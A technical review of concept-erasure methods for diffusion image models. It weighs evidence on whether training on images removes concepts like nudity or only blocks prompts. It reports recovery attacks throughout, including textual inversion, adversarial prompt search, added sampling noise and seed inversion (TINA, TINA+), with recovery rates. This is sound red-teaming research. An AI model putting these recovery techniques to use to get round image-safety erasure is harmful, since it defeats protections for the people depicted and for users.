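Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, also train with unsafe and safe images, but they use them differently. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which enter the denoiser through extra cross-attention channels, as a prompt would. For an unsafe picture, the training target is ESD's, with the picture in place of the concept's name:

$$\epsilon_{\text{null}}^*-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}}^*-\epsilon_{\text{null}}^*)$$

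For a safe picture, the target points in the opposite direction, $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^*+\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^*-\epsilon_{\text{null}}^*)$, so the model learns what to draw instead. Masks hide the background so training focuses on the relevant part of each picture. The full method also trains on text.

Training on more images made the erasure more effective. Chen and colleagues ran the method with 10, 50, 100 and 200 training images and generated 500 pictures from five prompts that mention nudity. The recovery rate fell from 43.6% with 10 images to 18% with 200, with most of the drop between 10 and 50. FID also improved slightly, from 19.03 to 18.46.

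But the images had little effect without the text. The next table gives the recovery rates when Chen and colleagues left out parts of the method. The unedited model scored about 91% in their tests.

| Training signal | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Text only | 48% |
| Images only | 90% |
| Images with masks | 86% |
| Text and images | 32% |
| Text and images with masks | 18% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that text is needed to tie the images to a meaning, but the structure of the loss suggests a simpler reason. Training on images alone changes how the model responds to image prompts, and the test used text prompts. Erasing the model's response to pictures of nudity left its response to the word intact. So training with images doesn't necessarily act on the image prior. The effect depends on whether the images serve as prompts or as the noisy pictures that the model learns to denoise.

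### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues tried to tell from a model's behaviour which of two kinds of erasure had occurred. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but images of the concept have become unlikely, so the model produces something similar instead. They later defined removal more precisely as lowering the concept's *unconditional* likelihood, which is its likelihood under the image prior.

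One test tracked how a model's images of a concept changed during erasure. Researchers prompted the model with the concept's name at increasing strengths of the edit, generating 25 images per concept. They used CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, to measure how far the average image had moved from the original model's output. The distance grew fairly steadily with gradient ascent and task vectors, and the images often converged on one particular replacement. With both versions of ESD, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied, much like images generated without a prompt.

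The two definitions predict this pattern, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. Selective Amnesia's substitute for Brad Pitt, for example, would look consistent even if the model could still draw Pitt.

In their other tests, they tried to bring back erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 13 concepts were ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They used textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for adversarial prompts. They also devised a probe that keeps the concept's ordinary name in the prompt and adds extra noise at each denoising step. The noise changes the usual sampling path, which could expose a concept that the model avoids generating but has not lost. The probe makes 24 attempts per prompt and keeps the image that CLIP rates closest to the concept.

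The comparison includes two methods that harden the model against such searches. RECE repeatedly finds inputs that bring the concept back and edits the cross-attention weights to stop those inputs from working. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to collect such inputs, then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning that steers the model towards a chosen substitute.

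| Method | Named in the prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |

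All seven methods appear to erase the concept when the prompt names it. Textual inversion, however, brought it back in about two-thirds of images or more for UCE and ESD-x, compared with only 0.6% for gradient ascent and 6.2% for task vectors. Adding noise also brought the concept back for UCE and both versions of ESD, without an optimised input or access to the gradients. Lu and colleagues conclude that these three methods still encode the concept and guide away from it only weakly.

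### Other explanations for the low scores

Besides using images, gradient ascent and task vectors change weights throughout the denoiser, while UCE and ESD-x change only cross-attention. ESD-u and ESD-x use the same text-keyed loss but change different layers, and their recovery rates under textual inversion were 31.8% and 65.9%, respectively. The choice of layers can therefore halve recovery even without a forget set. The remaining gap may well be due to the images, but no two methods in the table differ only in whether they use images.

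A bigger problem is that a low score under textual inversion doesn't by itself establish that the model has lost the concept, because it can also come from blocking the inputs that lead to it. STEREO, which finds inputs that still produce the concept and trains against them, scored 6.3% under textual inversion, practically the same as task vectors, and did better than either image-trained method against added noise. *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO withstands a search for word vectors, though with lower image quality. STEREO completed half-finished pictures of the concept more often than gradient ascent or task vectors did, which is some evidence that it leaves more of the concept in the model. But task vectors could still fill in the missing part of a Van Gogh.

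The searches may also be too weak. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) explains that a search over continuous word vectors has more freedom than a search over actual prompts. Textual inversion should therefore recover at least as much as UnlearnDiffAtk. It did for five of the seven methods, but for gradient ascent it recovered 0.6% and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered 6.5%. The two procedures allow different numbers of attempts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the low result for textual inversion is at least partly a failure of the search, and gradient ascent is the method with the best score. Lu and colleagues also show pictures of a church that the noise probe recovered after both optimised searches had failed.

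The resistant models may also have become worse at drawing in general. Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO also did the most harm to unrelated concepts, so these models' failure to draw a church may come mostly from general damage rather than from losing the concept.

There are other ways to address the weakness of single names besides training on images. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, 2026) replaces the keyword with a varied set of prompts and reports stronger erasure and better resistance to adversarial recovery. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes the concept by the signals it produces inside the cross-attention layers during generation. On held-out prompts, this description captured about five times as much of the concept as one built from the text vectors. The method then edits only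 the cross-attention weights. Much recent work on newer models also still identifies the concept by text, using a recipe that *BEM* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) traces back to ESD.

### How far the argument reaches the four methods

Lu and colleagues didn't test Selective Amnesia, SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands, so their results for gradient ascent and task vectors may not apply to those methods. Scissorhands is the most similar to what they tested, because its repair stage includes gradient ascent. In Stable Diffusion, EraseDiff and SalUn rely on substitute prompts instead. Selective Amnesia is the least similar, and Park and colleagues class it with the methods that depend on prompts.

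Chen and colleagues tested SalUn, ESD and Bi-Erasing on nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the recovery rate from 1.4% to 11.3% for SalUn, from 20.4% to 76.1% for ESD, and from 15.3% to 62.7% for Bi-Erasing, so SalUn was by far the hardest of the three to break with prompts. However, SalUn's images often had little to do with the prompt, and its FID on ordinary captions was 33.6, compared with 14.8 for the original model.

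## The case that it mainly cuts the link from name to image

The best evidence for removal came from gradient ascent and task vectors, which make the model worse at denoising pictures of the concept. In Stable Diffusion, Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff train the model to make a different prediction when the prompt names the concept, which is easier. Critics of erasure argue that the model learns this easier change, so it stops responding to the name but can still draw the concept.

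### What each loss constrains

The table describes the forgetting terms that the four methods use on Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Images in the forgetting term | Prompt given with them | Training target | Term for the null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | Substitutes, such as middle-aged men for Brad Pitt | The concept's name | The noise added to the substitute | None |
| SalUn | The concept | Its own prompt | The model's prediction for another prompt | None |
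| EraseDiff | The concept | Its own prompt | The model's prediction for another prompt | None |
| Scissorhands | The concept | Its own prompt | Any prediction with a larger error | None |

None of the objectives published by Heng and Soh, Fan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Wu and Harandi has a term for the null prompt. The terms that preserve other images don't use the null prompt either, because they pair each retained image with its own prompt.

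Some parts of these methods act on the weights, so they affect every prediction. Selective Amnesia's Fisher penalty holds important weights near their original values, and SalUn's mask freezes half of the weights. Both tend to keep the null prediction unchanged. Scissorhands must change the null prediction when it overwrites weights, but its repair stage can restore that prediction.

If the training code also blanks out some prompts at random during erasure, part of the forgetting term acts on the null prediction. Scissorhands would then make the null prediction worse on pictures of the concept. Selective Amnesia would only train the model to draw more middle-aged men when given the null prompt, without directly making Brad Pitt's face any less likely.

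### A small edit with a large effect

Guidance can make such an edit look more thorough than it is. Take a single number in the predicted noise, and suppose that a high value pushes the picture towards a church. Before erasure, the null prediction is 0.2 and the prediction for "church" is 0.8. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler uses

$$0.2+7.5\,(0.8-0.2)=4.7$$

Erasure then lowers the prediction for "church" to 0.25 and leaves the null prediction alone:

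$$0.2+7.5\,(0.25-0.2)=0.575$$

The guided value has fallen by 88%, so the prompt probably no longer produces a church. But a sampler run on the null prompt uses 0.2, as before, so any seed latent that led to a church under the null prompt in the original model still does.

The formula also makes erasure less effective when it removes the concept from the prior. Suppose that erasure lowers the null prediction as well, from 0.2 to 0.15. The guided value for "church" then rises from 0.575 to $0.15+7.5\times0.10=0.9$, because the sampler amplifies the gap between the two predictions. A developer who tunes a method by testing it on prompts that name the concept therefore has no reason to prefer settings that also change the prior.

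Guidance also amplifies whatever other inputs bring back. If a different phrase still gives a prediction of 0.5, the guided value is 2.45, about half the original value.

### The weights are shared

Defenders of image-trained erasure can reply that the null prediction comes from the same network, so it may move even though no loss asks it to. How far it moves depends on how much the two predictions rely on the same weights. Let $g_c$ and $g_{\text{null}}$ be the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the weights. If training shifts the concept prediction by a small amount $\Delta_c$ along its own gradient, the null prediction shifts by about

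$$\Delta_{\text{null}}\approx\frac{\langle g_{\text{null}},g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,\Delta_c$$

Suppose a network has two weights, one that processes the image and one that only affects the response to text. Let $g_c=(1,2)$ and $g_{\text{null}}=(1,0)$. The fraction is then 1/5, so if both predictions respond at a constant rate, lowering the concept prediction by 0.55 lowers the null prediction by 0.11, from 0.2 to 0.09.

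The retain set counteracts this effect. Pictures of clothed people also depend on the image weight, so the retain term pushes that weight back toward its original value, and more of the erasure comes from changing the text weight.

Such side effects do occur. In Heng and Soh's experiments, erasing Angelina Jolie slightly changed the model's pictures of Jennifer Aniston. But that example shows only that one prompt can affect another, and it is little evidence about the null prompt. Researchers can't tell from the losses how much of the concept survives, so they have to test the trained models.

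### Reaching the concept through a new word

Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They suspected that the methods were doing "input filtering", blocking the concept's name and similar prompts but leaving the concept reachable through other inputs. To check, they used textual inversion to learn a new word for the concept in each erased model, a test they call concept inversion.

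Of this report's four methods, only Selective Amnesia was among the seven. For celebrities, the researchers used Heng and Soh's own training script. For objects, the researchers chose pictures of kangaroos as substitutes and trained the layers outside cross-attention. The table shows how often a classifier or celebrity detector recognised the target.

| Concept | Original model, name | Selective Amnesia, name | Selective Amnesia, learned word |
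|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| Gas pump | 76.6% | 0.6% | 54.8% |
| Church | 79.6% | 56.2% | 65.6% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.2% | 87.0% |
| Average of ten objects | 77.9% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Brad Pitt | 90.2% | 0.0% | 66.6% |
| Angelina Jolie | 91.6% | 9.6% | 67.7% |

The results for French horns and Brad Pitt fit well with the criticism that erasure mainly filters the input. After erasure, the name produced almost no images of the concept, but a newly learned word brought it back in most images. The church results are weaker evidence because the erasure had mostly failed even before a new word was learned.

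Chain saws and English springers hardly returned at all. On average, Selective Amnesia resisted this test better than the other six methods for objects, but not for celebrities, where its average of 67.1% was slightly worse than ESD's 60.7% and UCE's 62.3%. The choice of substitutes may explain some of this difference, because a model can draw an ordinary man for "Brad Pitt" by changing only the likeness, but has to change nearly everything in the picture to draw a kangaroo for "chain saw".

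General damage to the models could also explain some of the low scores. In the few cases where concept inversion failed, Pham and colleagues found that the erased models sometimes drew poor pictures even for unrelated prompts. Their examples come from models with Van Gogh's style erased, so it isn't clear whether this applies to the chain saws.

Two of the seven methods steer the sampler without changing the weights, so they can't have removed anything from the model. Among the other five, average recognition of objects rose from 3.5% with the concept's name to 50% with the learned word, and recognition of celebrities rose from 1.5% to 63%. Artistic styles also came back. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how closely pictures matched an artist's style, and the average across all seven methods rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

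For nudity, with the learned word added to the I2P prompts, the erased models produced an average of 171 detected body parts, compared with 100 for the original model on the same prompts without it. The higher count doesn't mean erasure made the models worse, because most of the I2P prompts don't call for nudity on their own.

The learned words also produced the concept in the original Stable Diffusion. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* treats this as further evidence that erasure merely moves the concept to different inputs. But if the same vector produces the concept before and after erasure, a simpler reading is that the concept didn't move. The edit probably changed the model's response near the name and left that vector's meaning unchanged.

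This evidence depends on textual inversion being unable to teach the model something new. As a control, Pham and colleagues used it to try to recover four film characters from the original model. It worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in a large public image collection of the kind used for training, than for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099, who appear rarely or never. As a second control, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and textual inversion recovered zero less well from that model. Both comparisons rest on sample pictures, and they show that textual inversion does worse on unfamiliar concepts, but not that it always fails. A recovery rate of 87% for French horns is hard to attribute to textual inversion alone, but a low rate could include pictures it assembled from related concepts.

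### Reaching it through the seed

A learned word still enters through the text encoder and cross-attention. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for the concept in the seed latent instead. They reasoned that an erased model should have no plausible seed that produces a good picture of the concept. Their study covers three of the four image-trained methods, omitting Selective Amnesia.

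Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. Not every method had a model for every concept. SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands had models for all but Van Gogh. For each picture of a concept, the researchers used the erased model to find a seed through ReNoise, a corrected form of inversion, with the picture's caption as the prompt. The model then generated a picture from that seed. They did the same with ordinary COCO photographs for comparison.

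They used peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, to measure how closely the new picture matched the old one. A score of 25 dB, which they treat as high quality, means a typical pixel error of about 5.6% of the full brightness range. At 34 dB the error is about 2%.

### How likely is a seed?

A good match isn't enough, because the sampler might need a seed that it would never draw by chance. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also calculated each seed's negative log-likelihood. For a seed $z$ with $k$ independent standard Gaussian entries, this is

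$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i^2$$

A Stable Diffusion seed has $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ entries, and the average value of $z_i^2$ is 1, so a typical seed scores about 23,200, with a standard deviation of only about 90.

Lower scores mean higher likelihood, but the best seeds score close to the typical value, not as low as possible. A seed of all zeros, for example, scores only about 15 thousand, and the model produces poor images from it because its training didn't include such inputs.

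The study's main measure, the relative distance, compares the scores of seeds for pictures of the concept with those of seeds for ordinary photographs:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{concept seeds},\ \text{random seeds})}{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{photograph seeds},\ \text{random seeds})}$$

EMD is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one set of scores must shift to match another. A large $d$ would mean that erasure had pushed the concept into unlikely seeds and left ordinary photographs in likely ones. At $d=1$, the seeds for both kinds of picture are equally far from typical.

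The individual distances are probably squared, since they are often in the hundreds of thousands while the scores being compared are near 23,000. If so, a value of 2.43 means that seeds for the concept were only about 1.6 times as far from typical as seeds for ordinary photographs.

### Results for the image-trained methods

The next table gives the relative distances for the three image-trained methods, with ESD and the original model for comparison. The second column shows the range of reconstruction quality across all five models.

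| Concept | Quality (dB) | Original | ESD | SalUn | EraseDiff | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.1–34.3 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Church | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.4–32.5 | 2.17 | 2.43 | 1.77 | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.05 |

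The erased models reproduced pictures of the concept about as accurately as the original did. For the three image-trained methods, the recovery rate ranged from 76% for tench to 100% for nudity, always within four percentage points of the original model's rate.

ESD, a text-keyed method, got the best score for erasure, on parachutes. Rusanovsky and colleagues report it as 2.49 in their discussion and 2.43 in their detailed results, both only a little above the original model's 2.17. Most of the score therefore comes from some difference between pictures of parachutes and ordinary photographs rather than from erasure.

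Averaged over the five concepts, the original model scored 1.62 and ESD 1.63, while SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands scored 1.43, 1.33 and 1.45. By this measure, the seeds that produce the concept were no less likely after training on images than after text-keyed erasure. Scissorhands scored better than the original model on tench but much worse on garbage trucks.

The ratio doesn't show how much two of the nudity models changed. In EraseDiff's model, the distance was 14 times as large as in the original for ordinary photographs and five times as large for nude pictures. For Scissorhands, the factors were 12 and seven, but for SalUn both were only about 1.4. So the defenders are right that training on images can change the network well beyond the concept's prompt. But selective erasure would affect nude pictures more than ordinary photographs, and in EraseDiff and Scissorhands the opposite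 happened.

Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity test with another inversion method, which adjusts the vectors of the null prompt to improve the match. SalUn's model reproduced recognisable nudity in 86% of pictures, compared with 97% for Scissorhands and 99% for the original model. SalUn's pictures were also less accurate, at 27.0 dB compared with 30.1 dB. This is a modest sign that SalUn changed something relevant, although its model still reproduced most of the nudity.

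### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether a single picture has more than one seed. For each concept, they chose five pictures and found at least ten seeds for each picture, starting every search from a different, unrelated photograph. They compared the seeds by cosine distance, which is 0 for seeds that point in the same direction and about 1 for independent random seeds. The averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, so the seeds were distinct but more alike than independent random seeds.

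The pictures matched less closely than before, at about 23 dB for churches and 24 dB for garbage trucks, both below the study's mark for high quality. Even so, for all three image-trained methods, a classifier recognised each concept either more often than in the original model's pictures or at most two percentage points less often.

The relative distances varied much more in this experiment. SalUn's was 0.06 for garbage trucks, so its seeds for trucks had far more typical scores than its seeds for ordinary photographs. ESD's reached 6.57 for Van Gogh, well above its best result with single seeds, but the original model's was already 4.89 for Van Gogh.

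For any one picture, the new seeds all lay at nearly the same distance from the seed that ordinary inversion had found. In one example the average distance was 152, with a standard deviation of 2.7, whereas two independent random seeds would be about 181 apart. Rusanovsky and colleagues describe the new seeds as lying on a sphere around the original one, and they suggest that complete erasure may be intractable if every picture has so many seeds.

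The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each search first looks for a different clean latent that the decoder turns into the same picture, then inverts that latent through the denoiser. Some of the variety among the seeds must therefore come from the decoder, which none of these erasure methods trains. This makes the number of seeds weak evidence of how much information about the concept remains in the denoiser.

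### A network that would pass

A plausible seed and an accurate picture don't prove that the denoiser knows the concept. Imagine a useless network that ignores its input and always predicts the same array of Gaussian noise, $\epsilon_0$. Standard inversion assumes that neighbouring latents give the same prediction, which is exactly true here, so it turns any image into

$$x_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\epsilon_0$$

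This seed is almost pure noise and has a typical likelihood. Running the sampler forwards subtracts the same noise and returns the original image, apart from rounding errors. The network would pass both tests for churches without having learned anything about them.

The likelihood can't reveal the trick because it depends only on the sum of the squared entries. Rearranging those entries, even into the faint outline of a church, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Real denoisers do respond to their input, but the example shows why the accurate reconstructions are weak evidence of memory. Xiang and colleagues used a randomly initialised network to raise the same concern, and Rusanovsky and colleagues consider it when they invert a scrambled picture of a church.

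Another problem is that if the caption for a church contains the word "church", the test uses the prediction that erasure changed. Generation can also undo whatever the edited model did during inversion, as in the white-box tests of Weng and colleagues. Their black-box tests avoid both problems because they use the null prompt and take the seeds from the original model.

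## Recovery from inverted latents: the results and whether they can be trusted

The M-ErasureBench tests by Weng and colleagues showed that objects erased by ESD, UCE and Receler often return when generation starts from an inverted latent and the null prompt. All three methods define the concept by its prompt, so M-ErasureBench has no results for image-trained erasure.

Xiang and colleagues later used the inversion method TINA and an improved version, TINA+, to test models treated with SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands. These models also reproduced the erased concepts most of the time. A high recovery rate is hard to interpret, however, because inversion can also rebuild pictures from a network that has learned nothing.

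### Text-keyed methods in M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues used 150 pictures per class, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from five short prompts, and checked the outputs with a general-purpose object detector. They repeated the test with prompts other than the null prompt. The table gives recovery rates for seeds from the original model. The last column shows how often the object appears when the prompt names it and generation starts from an ordinary random seed.

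| Method | Null prompt | "image" | "object" | Object's name | Name, random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 57.3% | 40.7% | 53.1% | 39.5% | 26.5% |
| UCE | 95.2% | 58.9% | 36.9% | 34.7% | 18.5% |
| Receler | 79.0% | 44.8% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 15.0% |

Every prompt except the null prompt turns on guidance, which at a scale of 7.5 pulls the sampler away from the path that leads back to the picture. The prompt "image" names no erased concept, yet it cut UCE's rate from 95.2% to 58.9%. So much of the drop from the first column to the others is unrelated to erasure, and only the null prompt isolates the image prior. But when the prompt named the object, starting from an inverted latent instead of a random seed still raised the rate by 13 to 16 points.

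Receler's defence against adversarial prompts gave little protection against recovery from inverted latents. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Receler as inserting small adapter modules after the cross-attention layers and training them against adversarial prompts. This worked well for text, since adversarial prompts left Receler's recovery rate at 15% while raising ESD's from 26.5% to 66.7% and UCE's from 18.5% to 36.9%. But with seeds from the original model and no words, Receler's model drew the object 79% of the time. This rate was lower than UCE's, possibly because the adapters operate for every prompt, including the null prompt.

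Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model that the three methods had edited. The rates were 89.9% for ESD, 90.5% for Receler and 78.1% for UCE. For ESD and Receler, these seeds worked better than seeds from the original model, which is hard to explain. Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch places the seeds outside the region where erasure had taught the model to suppress the concept, but that doesn't fit UCE, whose rate fell. The black-box rates evidently depend on details of the seeds, so ESD's 57.3% is only a rough guide to how much of its image prior survived.

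### A repair during sampling

M-ErasureBench comes with a remedy called IRECE, short for Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure. It changes the sampling process and leaves the weights alone. At step 781 of 1,000, when the latent is still mostly noise, IRECE works out where in the picture the concept is. It gives a denoiser the concept's name and adds up the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each location responds to that name. The locations above a threshold form a mask $M$, and IRECE replaces the latent there with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$:

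$$x_t \leftarrow (1-M)\odot x_t + M\odot \xi$$

The erased model then continues as usual and has to fill the gap. The timing is a compromise, since intervening earlier disrupts the whole composition and intervening later leaves too few steps to blend in the new content.

For seeds that the erased models had produced, IRECE reduced recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. It worked much better for some objects than others. In ESD's model, recovery fell from 90.7% to 9.3% for trucks but only from 98.0% to 62.7% for automobiles. For about half of the classes, the object mostly disappeared and left the background, while for the others the model replaced it with something else.

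IRECE destroys the information about the object in the input seed and leaves the image prior unchanged. The automobiles may even be evidence that the prior still contains them, because unless the mask missed part of the car, the model must have drawn a new one from the surroundings and its own prior. As a safeguard, IRECE also has the same weakness as an output filter, because anyone with the weights can run the sampler without it.

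### An untrained network passes the test

A network can reproduce a picture it has learned nothing about, as Xiang and colleagues showed. They took an untrained denoiser with random weights and applied standard DDIM inversion with the null prompt to 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift. The same network then generated pictures from the resulting seeds. A classifier found Van Gogh's style in 48% of the first set, and a celebrity detector recognised Taylor Swift in 86% of the second.

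A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network predicts almost no noise, whatever its input. Each inversion step then only rescales the latent, and the seed is

$$x_T\approx\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;x_0$$

This is a faint copy of the picture, and running the sampler forwards restores its strength. A random network doesn't behave exactly like this, but the measurements fit, because its latents shrank. On a normal diffusion path, the latent keeps its overall strength as noise replaces the picture.

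The finding casts doubt on the white-box results from M-ErasureBench but not on the black-box ones. In the white-box tests, the same network inverted the picture and regenerated it, so part of the 92.9% for ESD could have the same cause. In the black-box tests, the seed came from the original model. A random network given that seed would be unable to follow the original's path back to the picture, and the simplified network above would only amplify the noise.

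Rusanovsky and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tried to make inversion fail. They cut a picture of a church into small square patches, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled picture with a model from which churches had been erased. They used ReNoise, the corrected form of inversion from their main experiments. The scrambled picture's seed had a negative log-likelihood of 23.89 thousand, about seven standard deviations above the average for random seeds. The intact church's seed had one of 23.05 thousand, about two standard deviations below the average.

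The reconstruction was also poor, matching the scrambled picture at only 15 dB, a typical pixel error of 18% of the brightness range. The intact church was reconstructed at about 26 dB, an error of 5%. After Rusanovsky and colleagues put the patches back in order, a classifier's score for "church" was about 0.0001, down from 0.99, although the CLIP similarity to the word was only 10% lower.

So inversion doesn't work equally well on every picture. But the experiment used only one scrambled picture, with sharp edges where the patches met. Hardly any training image has such edges, whereas a photograph of an unfamiliar object has ordinary edges, textures and lighting. The experiment suggests that inversion works less well on unnatural pictures, but it doesn't show how well a model can reproduce natural pictures of something it has never seen.

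Another example from the same study shows why likelihood needs a second measure. Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a very unlikely seed and then inverted it. Inversion found a seed with a reasonable likelihood, and only the weak match of 19.6 dB revealed the problem.

### More accurate inversion, more false positives

Xiang and colleagues designed TINA, published in March 2026, to make inversion with the null prompt more accurate. Without words to constrain the path, the small errors of standard inversion build up until the picture loses the details that identify the concept. TINA starts each step with the standard approximation, then adjusts the new latent until the two sides of the exact inversion equation are nearly equal. It uses only the erased model and keeps the prompt empty throughout.

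Xiang and colleagues tried this on an ESD model, aiming to recover tench. Standard inversion with a prompt that named the fish recovered it in 30% of pictures. TINA recovered it in 46% with too few adjustments and in 70% with the full number. They also compared TINA with EasyInv, a recent general-purpose inversion method, using an empty prompt for both.

| Model with tench erased | EasyInv | TINA |
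|---|---|---|
| ESD | 24% | 70% |
| EraseDiff | 26% | 68% |
| SalUn | 30% | 72% |
| Scissorhands | 34% | 78% |
| STEREO | 24% | 72% |

The models are the same in both columns, so most of the difference comes from the inversion method. If Xiang and colleagues had used only EasyInv, the 24% recovery rate would have looked like fairly successful erasure.

The rates also depend on how each study counted recoveries. Weng and colleagues recovered objects from ESD models 92.9% of the time with standard inversion, far more often than EasyInv recovered tench. But their detector only had to find broad classes such as birds and trucks, while the tench classifier had to pick one species of fish from 1,000 categories. They also used the same sampler for inversion and generation, whereas Xiang and colleagues inverted with DDIM and generated with a different sampler. Given these differences, it makes little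 sense to compare percentages across the two studies.

TINA's accuracy made its results harder to interpret. On the random network, which had never been trained on paintings, it recovered Van Gogh's style in 60% of pictures and Taylor Swift in 88%, slightly more than standard inversion did. On STEREO's trained model, it recovered Van Gogh's style in only 44%. TINA's results therefore can't establish by themselves that an erased model still contains a concept.

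### Checking the energy of the path

TINA+, published in August 2026, no longer inverts the first tenth of the path step by step. It adds ordinary random noise to the picture to reach that point, then inverts from there. Staniszewski and colleagues had found that inversion errors concentrate in this early stretch. The change also makes the test harder to pass by accident, because the network has to remove that noise itself when it generates the picture.

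The other change concerns the latent's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries. When one adds noise to a clean latent $x_0$ in the usual way, the expected energy at step $t$ follows from the formula for $x_t$. The picture and the noise are independent, so their cross term averages zero, and each of the $D$ entries of the noise has an average square of 1:

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\|x_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

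The variance around this value is

$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\|x_0\|^2$$

TINA+ expresses the energy of each inverted latent as a number of standard deviations from the expected value:

$$r_t=\frac{\|x_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

It adds a penalty if $r_t$ falls below −10, which steers the search away from paths on which the latent shrinks.

This requirement is loose. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $D$ is 16,384, so near the end of the path the expected energy is about 16,400, with a standard deviation of about 181. The energy can fall 11% below the expected value before the penalty starts, and TINA+ doesn't penalise high energy at all. A faint copy of the picture, as in the simplified network above, would have an energy about 90 standard deviations below the expected value.

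The next table shows how often each version wrongly "recovered" a concept from the random network.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with the noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ (noisy start and energy penalty) | 0% | 0% |

For trained models, the changes made little difference. The average recovery rate over the five models in the earlier tench comparison was 72.0% with both TINA and TINA+. For Van Gogh's style, the average over eight text-keyed methods fell from 69.5% to 66.8%. If the erased models had returned these pictures in the same way as the random network, the rates should have collapsed. This is the best evidence in either paper that TINA's results on trained models weren't mostly false positives of that kind.

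The energy penalty can't exclude every kind of false positive, though. If a useless network always predicted the same array of Gaussian noise, the energy would stay normal throughout. The network would still do somewhat worse with the noisy start, because it couldn't remove the fresh noise and would leave the picture grainy. The likelihood that Rusanovsky and colleagues used has the same limitation as energy, since both depend only on the sum of the squared entries.

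### Image-trained and text-keyed methods compared

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on eight erasure methods and four objects (churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench). For each object they inverted 50 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure methods not already described are SPM, which adds small adapters to the model, and AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts that an optimiser has found to bring the concept back. The table shows average rates over the four objects, including those for UnlearnDiffAtk, the most successful text attack in the comparison.

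| Method | Defined mainly by | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | Prompt | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| SPM | Prompt | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Scissorhands | Images | 10.0% | 86.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | Prompt | 8.5% | 85.0% |
| EraseDiff | Images | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| SalUn | Images | 49.0% | 82.5% |
| ESD | Prompt | 50.5% | 78.0% |
| STEREO | Prompt | 6.0% | 72.5% |

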